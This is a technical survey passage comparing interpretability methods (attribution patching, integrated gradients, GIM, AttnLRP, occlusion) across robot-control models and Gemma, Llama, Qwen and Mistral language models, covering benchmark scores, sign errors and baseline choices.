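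### Two robot-control models

One of the largest differences between two models comes from robotics. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each combines a vision-language model with a smaller transformer, called the action expert, that generates the movements.

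They corrupted the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then patched the attention output of each layer in the action expert and measured how the error of the predicted movement changed. They used attribution patching on 10,000 moments from recorded robot demonstrations and checked some of the layers with activation patching.

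| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Attribution patching was an excellent substitute for activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but almost useless in π0.5. The worst cases were reversed directions, where attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 at four layers, while activation patching measured effects between −0.05 and −0.35. Excluding these raised the Spearman correlation for π0.5 to 0.251 but left the Pearson correlation at 0.097, so they account for only part of the failure.

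The two action experts receive language differently. In π0.5, the action expert shares attention layers with the vision-language model, so the movement tokens attend directly to the instruction. GR00T N1.7 uses separate cross-attention layers, and only every fourth layer brings in language. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis, since the models differ in many other ways. They also ran each model at its released numerical precision, which can vary between parts of a model. Estimates that are too small by a factor of a hundred or more could therefore come from a numerical problem or from strong nonlinearity, and repeating the test at full precision would help to tell which.

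The vision-language part of π0.5 is built on a Gemma model. On the indirect-object task, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.942 with activation patching for attention outputs in Gemma 2 2B, about ten times the correlation in π0.5's action expert. Testing the method only on the text model would have greatly overstated how well it works in the action expert.

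## Method rankings in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models

Testing whether the best method in one family is also the best in another requires running the same methods on the same texts in several families. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, using seven instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion. The models answered yes-or-no questions from six datasets on reading comprehension (BoolQ), fact-checking (FEVER and SciFact), film reviews, tweets and hate speech.

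Edin and colleagues compared gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG) and three methods that alter the backward pass. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between each neuron's activation on the real input and on a baseline. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with special rules for attention. GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which Edin and colleagues developed, adjusts the gradient where parts of the model can compensate for one another. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma. Edin and colleagues left out perturbation methods because these took too much compute, so their results only rank gradient methods against one another.

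On BoolQ, the two simplest methods, gradient × input and IG, rank in opposite orders in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In Gemma 2 2B, gradient × input has a comprehensiveness of 0.09 and IG has 0.51. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, gradient × input has 0.27 and IG has about 0. But IG has 0.48 in Qwen 2.5 3B, so model family alone does not explain its failure in the 1.5B model.

The table gives averages over the six datasets. The first number is comprehensiveness (higher is better) and the second is sufficiency (lower is better).

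| Model | Gradient × input | IG | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.45 | | 0.56 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.41 | | 0.42 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.39 | 0.73 / 0.36 |
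| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.07 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.40 |

AttnLRP and GIM are the two best methods in all five Llama and Qwen models, and GIM also leads in Gemma. IG ranges from a close second in Gemma 2 2B to last in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Whether a method's rank carries over from one model to another therefore depends on the method.

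GIM had some advantages in this comparison. Its baseline was the embedding of a space, which the tests also used to replace tokens. Edin and colleagues also chose one of GIM's settings using Gemma 2 2B's results on two of the six datasets.

### Rankings that work better upside down

The low scores do not mean that gradient × input carries no information. Edin and colleagues defined comprehensiveness slightly differently from DeYoung and colleagues. They replaced tokens one after another, starting with the highest-scored, and averaged the relative drop in the output $f$ over all $N$ steps:

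$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x)-f(x\setminus \text{top } i)}{f(x)}$$

Sufficiency here is the same average, but with replacement starting from the lowest-scored token. A method's sufficiency therefore equals the comprehensiveness it would have with its ranking reversed. A random ranking has the same expected value on both tests, and any method whose comprehensiveness is below its sufficiency would do better with its ranking reversed.

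By this criterion, gradient × input and DeepLIFT do better in all seven models with their token rankings reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, reversed gradient × input would have a comprehensiveness of 0.56 and a sufficiency of 0.14, almost the same as GIM, and in Gemma 2 9B it would match GIM. Gradients in the Gemma models identify the important tokens, but with the wrong sign.

IG has the same problem in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where reversing its ranking would swap its scores of 0.07 and 0.68. Its comprehensiveness is at most 0.03 on five datasets but 0.40 on tweets, which had by far the shortest prompts.

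The baseline is one possible cause. Exact IG scores add up to the difference $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, so if the baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ gives a higher output than the real text, the total is negative and the important tokens may get the most negative scores. Too few steps or low numerical precision could also distort the scores. Edin and colleagues do not give IG's baseline, number of steps or precision when they describe their setup. Anyone who repeats the experiment can test for these causes by running the model on the baseline and checking whether the scores add up to this difference.

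Using the gradient's norm would also remove the sign problem, because a norm is never negative. The gradient norm did best on BERT in two earlier studies, but Edin and colleagues did not include it, so their results do not show that plain gradients fail on newer models.

The scores in the table are harder to compare between models than the rankings. When Edin and colleagues tested GIM without one of its adjustments, one average sufficiency was 1.10. This is impossible if $f$ is a probability, so $f$ is probably a logit. A logit has no natural zero, and dividing by it can stretch one model's scores more than another's.

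Edin and colleagues also write that they kept only examples that every model classified correctly. This conflicts with their accuracy figures for the 199 film reviews, where Llama 3.2 1B called every review positive and got half of them wrong. If they included all 199, the film-review results for that model are based on the same prediction for every review.

### Scoring circuits

The ranking of methods for internal components also changes between families. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well different methods find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them, called edges, that is enough for the model to do a task. Each method scores the edges, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scored share $k$ of them. It then patches all the other edges with activations from a different prompt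 and measures the logit difference $m$ between the right answer and a wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge patched. If the logit difference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything patched and 6 in the circuit, faithfulness is 1.5. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer.

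The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's edges. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio, where higher is better. Circuits that recover nothing below 100 percent still score 0.25, because the full model always has a faithfulness of 1. The circuit with half the edges has 40 percent of the total weight, so the score depends much more on large circuits than on small ones.

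The table shows this ratio on the indirect-object task. Exact patching replaces one edge at a time and measures the effect. Attribution patching with integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over five steps as the input embeddings move from the other prompt to the real one.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
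| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | | |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 2.54 |

Exact patching scores higher than attribution patching with IG on GPT-2 small but lower on Qwen. The rankings are the same on a separate test set with new names and objects, where exact patching scores 2.39 against 1.89 on GPT-2 and 1.20 against 1.73 on Qwen. Exact patching also scores lower on Qwen in a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, at 0.85 against 1.16. Mueller and colleagues left out methods that took more than a week to run, so there are no exact patching results for Gemma or Llama.

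Plain attribution patching does no better than random on Qwen, and the sign is again at least part of the problem. Mueller and colleagues also computed a second metric, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is best, and for this they ranked edges by absolute value. Attribution patching then got 0.15 on Qwen, against 0.72 for random scores, so it finds edges with strong effects but often gets their direction wrong. Exact patching still does poorly when the sign is ignored, with a distance of 0.49 on Qwen against 0.02 for attribution patching with IG.

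### Exact patching as a reference

Activation patching, which the previous section's comparisons treated as correct, measures the effect of changing one component while everything else stays the same, but a circuit test changes most of the model at once. In the earlier example $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, exact patching would score both features zero, so they would be left out of the circuit, even though removing both drops the output to 0. IG would include them. A gradient estimate that correlates poorly with activation patching can therefore still find a better circuit.

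Mueller and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the results on Qwen. The other is that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow. Running IG on the same reduced set would help distinguish between these explanations. A method that learns which edges to keep by patching many of them together scored only 0.98 on Qwen, which counts against the first explanation. However, that method is designed to match the model's behaviour, not to raise the score.

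They also tested the methods on a small transformer that they had trained to contain a known circuit. The score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Attribution patching scored 0.73, its IG version 0.71 and exact patching 0.28. Too few examples would push the score towards 0.5, not far below it. Exact patching's ranking is therefore informative but reversed, and flipping it would give 0.72. The cause is unknown, and could as easily be a sign convention in the software as a limit of the method.

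Later entries to the benchmark include a second perturbation method that works on GPT-2 but not on Qwen. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that this method, which measures the effect of whole paths from input to output, scored 2.24 on GPT-2 and 0.35 on Qwen. A combination of three gradient methods and a learned mask scored 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen. Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. They removed such edges, made other changes, and scored 2.39 on Llama, compared with 2.08 for attribution patching with IG. Small gaps between these entries and the older methods mean little, because the older methods' results seem to come from a different test set.

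GIM has the highest ratio in nine of the benchmark's eleven combinations of model and task. The exceptions are GPT-2 and the colour task on Llama, where attribution patching with IG on single neurons scores 1.87 and GIM scores 1.65. The neuron-level method's high score does not carry over to school science questions in the same multiple-choice format, where it scores 0.26 on the same Llama model, no better than random.

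On the distance score, GIM only matches attribution patching with IG. Edin and colleagues consider that score flawed because it can penalise a method for correctly including components that work against the answer. But a ratio of 3.54 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so the distance is the more relevant of the two scores for an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves.

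### Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, did include perturbation methods. One of these, Value Zeroing, sets one token's representation to zero at a time and measures the effect. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on film reviews (IMDb), short review sentences (SST2) and BoolQ. In their deletion test, they removed 5 percent of the tokens at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded how often the answer changed after each step. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

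| Method | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST2 | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST2 | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.349 | 0.258 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.306 |
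| IG | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.281 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

The best method depends on the task in the same way for Llama and Mistral. On reviews, Value Zeroing and attention weights do best, and some gradient methods do worse than random scores. On BoolQ, all three gradient methods beat both Value Zeroing and attention weights. Averaged over the three datasets, the rankings of all nine methods in the study have a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the two models. In the opposite test, which adds the highest-scored tokens first, the correlation is 0.77. These are only two models of similar size, but a team switching between them could have kept its method ranking if its task stayed the same.

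Gradient × input is one of the best methods on BoolQ, which seems to contradict Edin and colleagues' finding that it did worse than its own reverse on the same Llama model. The sign may explain this too, if Huang and Chan used the size of gradient × input and ignored its sign. That would explain why it performs almost exactly like the plain gradient on BoolQ, and it would be consistent with another of their tests, which requires scores between 0 and 1. Atanasova and colleagues found a similar gap on BERT between the L2 norm of gradient × input and its signed average.

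In that other test, each token survives with a probability equal to its score, and the test measures how far the model's output distribution moves. In its original form, methods with higher average scores kept more words. On Llama's film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and IG kept 18, so the test compared very different amounts of text. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

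$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With this correction, Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's combination of gradients and attention, had the best average in both models when the test removed important words. No method clearly led when the test kept them. However, they chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the same test scores, and did not tune the other methods this way. In one of the two models, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520 and random scores averaged 0.499. On Llama 3.1 70B, gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT all fell slightly below random scores when the test removed important words, although Huang and Chan ran that model with weights compressed to 4 bits.

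Their timings show that perturbation methods are slow, which is why other researchers leave them out. For one film review on Llama 8B, gradient × input took 0.63 seconds, integrated gradients (IG) took 6.45 seconds, and Value Zeroing, a perturbation method, took 45.2 seconds.

### Mistakes on standard benchmarks

Most of these tests use short tasks that the models usually get right. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead studied mistakes that Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters made on benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and agents that use tools (GAIA2, where prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens). For each mistake, they found the first wrong token and a better alternative, then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input tokens.

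They compared three methods on 60 mistakes by masking the highest-scored tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

CP-LRP is an older form of relevance propagation. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but the model used one. The gradient highlighted mainly words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both forms of relevance propagation highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

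AttnLRP's lead matches its strong results on Qwen 2.5, so this lead seems to carry over to the family's next generation and to much longer prompts. But the test counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. The test also has no random baseline, and Tan and colleagues ran it on only one model family.

Tan and colleagues also selected which mistakes to analyse, keeping only those where the model recovered once the wrong token was replaced. This left 17 to 41 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. For most of the instruction, programming and agent mistakes they kept, they judged that the token scores showed what had gone wrong, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. These judgements were partly subjective. On the programming tasks, two annotators initially agreed in 47 percent of cases, and in 88 percent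 after discussing the categories.

Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained. In one, the smaller model had to give the next digit of $1.0175^{20} \approx 1.4$ and wrote 0 instead of 1. The prompt contained every relevant number, and the error was probably in the calculation, which input-token scores cannot show.

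## Finding the decisive example in a prompt: Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral

Deletion tests rank attribution methods without establishing which parts of the text a model used. Bastings and colleagues solved this for BERT by planting shortcuts, so they knew the correct attribution. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built a test with a known answer for decoders that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They ran gradient methods and occlusion, which they call input erasure, on three model families.

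### One example settles the rule

In their add-or-multiply task, a short prompt could look like this:

> aa → aaaa
> hh → hhhh
> vvv → vvvvv
> i →

The first two examples fit either of two rules, adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. The third fits only addition, because doubling would give six letters, so the right answer is "iii" and not "ii". Without the third example, either rule could apply, so an attribution method should give it the highest score.

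Four other tasks follow the same plan.

| Task | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Output the character in a fixed position | Output the character that differs from the rest |
| Verb-object | "True" if the verb is "like" | "True" if the object is a city |
| Tense-article | "True" if the verb ends in "-ing" | "True" if the first word is "The" |
| Pos-title | "True" if there is an adjective | "True" if the sentence is in title case |

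In the sixth task, associative recall, the prompt pairs words or letters with numbers and then repeats one of them. The decisive example is the pair that contains the repeated item.

Ye and colleagues wrote 360 questions per task, with 10, 50 or 100 examples in each prompt. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions where the decisive example gets the highest score, and top-2 accuracy is the share where it gets one of the two highest. They added the second measure because a model needs at least one example besides the decisive one to work out the rule. With ten examples, guessing gives a top-1 accuracy of 10 percent and a top-2 accuracy of 20 percent. With a hundred, it gives 1 and 2 percent.

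The six models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) and Mistral 7B. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?* (2024), used 200 questions per task, did not include Mistral, and reached similar conclusions. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task so that they could solve it, and analysed only correct answers. The general pattern was the same without fine-tuning.

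After fine-tuning, accuracy was above 94 percent in all but one combination of model and task. Each rule was correct for half the questions, so a model that ignored the decisive example would get only about half of them right. The models must therefore use the decisive example, which makes it a sound known answer for testing attribution methods.

### From token scores to example scores

For occlusion, Ye and colleagues hid a whole example by blocking attention to it in every layer, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions. For the gradient methods (gradient norm with $p=1$, gradient × input, and IG from a zero baseline), they scored each token and added up the scores within each example.

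Summing token scores can favour an example merely because it is longer. In add-or-multiply, an example with $x$ letters is ambiguous only if $x+2=2x$, so $x$ must be 2. The decisive example always has a different number of letters, and if it has more, its sum can include more gradient norms. Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis with the highest token score in place of the sum and found the same overall pattern, so length is probably not the main reason for the results. But a method could still find the decisive example merely because it is unusual. A baseline that picks the most unusual example in each prompt would show how much this matters.

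One baseline picked the example most similar to the question and its answer. It was fairly strong, though the gradient norm often beat it.

### Which rankings hold across the families

Occlusion generally had the highest accuracy on both measures. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm was usually the most accurate, especially in top-2 accuracy, and IG had the lowest accuracy on all six tasks. Attention weights mostly failed. These are general trends across Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, and scores varied considerably between tasks and models. No method did well on verb-object, tense-article or pos-title. Ye and colleagues show each model's results in bar charts and give exact attribution accuracies for only two Gemma models, so small differences between families are hard to assess.

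Occlusion ranked first, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method in general. The decisive example is by definition the one whose removal makes the task unsolvable, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours occlusion. They also left out LIME and Shapley values, so occlusion is the only perturbation method in the comparison. In ordinary text, it is less clear what to remove as a unit. Occlusion also needs one extra run per example, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all leave-one-out scores at once.

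The design does not favour any one gradient method as plainly, so the ranking among these methods is more informative. The gradient norm had also beaten gradient × input on BERT. Ye and colleagues suggest that gradient × input does worse because the length of an embedding mostly reflects irrelevant properties such as word frequency. Signs could also matter, because two tokens in an example that score +5 and −4 sum to only 1, while their norms would add up. However, taking the highest token score avoids this cancellation, and it did not change the overall pattern.

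IG's last place is harder to interpret because IG did far better than gradient × input in Edin and colleagues' deletion tests on Gemma 2 2B. The two methods therefore ranked in the same order across three model families on one test, but switched order between tests on Gemma 2 models.

Ye and colleagues also applied IG to only the probability of the right answer, $p_{\text{right}}$, whereas they applied occlusion, the gradient norm and gradient × input to $p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}$, where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the answer under the other rule. If these two probabilities sum to 1, the difference equals $2p_{\text{right}} - 1$, so its gradient is twice that of $p_{\text{right}}$ and the ranking stays the same. But near IG's baseline, the model may give most of the probability to other tokens, and the two outputs can lead to different rankings.

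Datta, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They found that IG reliably captures the influence of individual examples, that later examples generally get higher scores, and that the prompt's format affects how well IG works. Ye and colleagues also found that position matters, since IG did better on associative recall in Gemma 2 2B when the decisive example was near the end. The two papers' conclusions need not conflict, because an example can influence a prediction without determining the rule.

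### When the model has a default answer

Occlusion should be almost perfect on these tasks, but with Gemma 2 2B it found the decisive example in only 56.0 percent of linear-or-distinct questions. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and counted how often the model still answered correctly. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Still correct, rule A | Still correct, rule B | Occlusion, top-1 | Occlusion, top-2 |
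|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0 | 0.5 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5 | 65.5 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Verb-object | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| Tense-article | 98.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Pos-title | 68.5 | 31.5 | 51.1 | 59.0 |

On linear-or-distinct, rule A is to output the character in a fixed position, and Gemma nearly always follows it when the examples are ambiguous. When rule A is correct, Gemma can get the answer right without the decisive example. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.99 with all the examples and 0.98 without the decisive one. Removing some other example could easily have a larger effect, so occlusion can rank the decisive example anywhere.

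A calculation supports this explanation. If occlusion always found the decisive example on the half of the questions where the default rule is wrong, and performed at chance on the other half, its top-1 accuracy would be $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 10 = 55$ percent and its top-2 accuracy 60 percent. These are close to the actual 56.0 and 58.2.

But the two accuracies in each row add up to about 100 percent, so the default answer is correct for about half the questions in every task. Yet occlusion reached 92.2 percent on add-or-multiply. The model's confidence probably explains the difference. If the model gives the two answers similar probabilities when the decisive example is missing, removing that example sharply lowers the probability of the right answer, even where that answer remains the most likely. Pos-title has a similarly even split but a top-1 accuracy of only 51.1 percent. Perhaps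 the model is confident on each question there but favors different rules on different questions. Testing this would require the probabilities without the decisive example, not just the accuracies.

Deleting the decisive example would often leave the answer unchanged, as occlusion indicates. But changing that example to fit the other rule would usually change the answer, since Gemma 2 2B answers 99.0 percent of the linear-or-distinct questions correctly and each rule applies to half of them. An auditor who only deletes examples could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's answer doesn't depend on the decisive example. Replacing the example, as activation patching does with swapped prompts, would reveal the dependence.

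A similar problem occurs in newer models with facts they already know. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of documentation stating that a command works in version 1 of the pandas programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. They ran four attribution methods, mostly based on removing text, on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. For each model, they compared the rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning taught it the same information. On Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

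Trinh and colleagues call such changes unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. This standard is stricter than faithfulness to the model, since a lower score correctly describes a fine-tuned model that no longer needs the passage. But a user who takes the low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant will be misled.

### Larger models and longer prompts

Gradient methods tended to find the decisive example less often in larger models, but asking the model which example was most helpful worked better in larger models, particularly on associative recall and linear-or-distinct. A method that passes a check on Gemma 2 2B may therefore fail on Gemma 2 27B.

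Ye and colleagues do not identify a cause, and other results suggest that the trend is not universal. Zhang and Wang found that model size had little effect on the error of attribution patching in the indirect-object task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used gradients to trace losses of safety to training data, which is a different problem from scoring a prompt. Its signal in Qwen2.5-Coder models, on a measure where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

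Longer prompts were less of a problem for the gradient methods. In Gemma 2 2B, their accuracy stayed level or improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, although guessing became less likely to succeed. The accuracy of the model's own choice fell over the same range. However, these examples were short and similar in form. *TracLLM* (2025), a framework for tracing a model's output back to passages in a long context, also tested summed gradient norms and found them noisy and less effective.

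### Choosing a baseline without a mask token

On BERT, IG worked best with the mask token as its baseline, but ordinary decoders have no such token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens and has a learned mask embedding. The paper describes both zero vectors and padding tokens as out-of-distribution for ordinary decoders.

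Ye and colleagues compared these two baselines on Gemma 2 2B, and zero vectors gave higher top-2 accuracy than padding tokens on all six tasks. One possible reason is that Gemma 2 has no bias terms. An input of all zeros therefore stays zero through every layer, and the model gives every next token the same probability. A row of padding tokens doesn't produce this neutral output. Llama 2 and Mistral also lack bias terms, but Ye and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on them.

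Zero vectors create a different problem in models with RMSNorm. If the path has covered a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance from zero to an embedding with root mean square $r$, the vector after the first normalisation has a root mean square, before any learned scaling, of

$$\frac{\alpha r}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $r=1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, this value is 0 at the baseline, 0.71 after a thousandth of the path and above 0.99 after a hundredth. Gradients can be very large in that short stretch, and a sum over a few dozen points may approximate them poorly.

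*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that gradients often became infinite when training replaced some tokens with zero vectors, and that using the average of all token embeddings instead solved the problem. The average embedding would be another baseline to try for IG.

Ye and colleagues suspect that the path is the problem. The path from zero to the embedding of "excellent" may pass near words such as "okay" and "good", which belong to the same scale. But an input halfway between zero and a whole prompt of examples may no longer describe the same task, so the gradients there may provide little information about how the model solved it.

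### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ye and colleagues tested this setting with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B on add-or-multiply, attributing only the final answer. The table gives percentages, with token scores added up as before. The last column shows the share of the total score assigned to the reasoning text instead of the examples.

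| Method | Top-1 | Top-2 | Share on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 11.3 | 17.4 | 82.1 |
| Gradient norm | 12.4 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| Gradient × input | 14.9 | 29.8 | 23.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 22.7 | 42.9 |

All four methods did worse when the model reasoned before answering than when it did not, and occlusion did about as well as guessing. Once the model has written down the rule or the result, hiding the original example hardly affects the last step. The gradient norm was best here only in top-2 accuracy, although Ye and colleagues conclude that it is still the best method.

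A possible remedy is to trace influence back through each generated sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this. In one mathematical example, its method identified every prompt sentence needed for the answer, while attributing the answer directly missed two of them.

Some newer models also require a different way of hiding examples. *Jevidence* (2026) points out that Qwen models with linear-attention layers have no attention weights to block in those layers, so a hidden token would still influence the output. Repeating Ye and colleagues' occlusion test on these models would require deleting each example's text, which also shifts the position of everything after it.

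## One architecture, two trainings: fine-tuned and instruction-tuned Gemma

Comparing a Gemma model with a Llama model changes both the architecture and the training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, held the architecture fixed by running the same attribution methods on two versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B (not the later Gemma 2 2B). They fine-tuned one version for each classification task and prompted the other, Google's instruction-tuned release, without further training.

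### The editor test

The test needs a second language model, the editor, which rewrites parts of a text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three editors, from Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and from GPT-J, with 6 billion. They hid 5 to 50 percent of the tokens in each training text, gave the editor the gapped text and its label, and trained it to restore the original. The editor thereby learns to fill gaps in a way that suits a label. The test then has four steps:

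1. Gemma labels a text, and an attribution method scores the tokens by how much they favour that label over the runner-up.
2. The program hides the top-scored 10 percent of the tokens, and the editor fills the gaps to suit the runner-up label.
3. Gemma labels the new text. If the label has changed, the test stops.
4. If not, the program hides another 10 percent, up to a limit of 50 percent.

For instance, the editor could turn "The film was a gorgeous surprise" into "The film was a nasty surprise". A method's score is the average share of tokens hidden, counting texts whose label never changes as 50 percent. Lower is better, because a method that finds the words Gemma relies on should need fewer edits.

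Unlike BERT, a decoder is not trained on mask tokens, so a fluent rewrite is less likely than masked text to be out of distribution. A rewrite test is also less circular than a deletion test, which repeats what occlusion does.

The editor can still change a label by replacing a word that never mattered. If the program hides "a" in the example, the editor can write "The film was no gorgeous surprise". A comparison with randomly chosen tokens corrects for this only on average.

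### Broken text in the two models

To check the rewrites, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the probability each Gemma model assigned to them. They counted a text as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99 percent of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of such texts for short review sentences (SST2) when the gradient norm ($p=1$) is used to choose the tokens.

| Replacement for the top-scored tokens | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
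|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia 1.4B | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Editor, Pythia 2.8B | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Editor, GPT-J | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Blocked attention | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6 | 97.5 |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every text with mask or unknown-word tokens was out of distribution, while few of the editors' texts were. With deletion, the out-of-distribution share varied by attribution method, from 19.9 percent for the gradient norm and 32.8 percent for occlusion to between 77 and 84 percent for IG, Kernel SHAP and gradient × input. A deletion test on this model would therefore compare methods on sets of texts with very different out-of-distribution rates.

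Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning made the other model insensitive to such damage. But the measure may have stopped working. By definition, about 1 percent of the untouched sentences lie beyond the threshold, so a figure of 0.0 means sentences full of mask tokens looked more normal than the originals by this measure. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce labels, and its probabilities for ordinary text may no longer be useful for detecting broken sentences.

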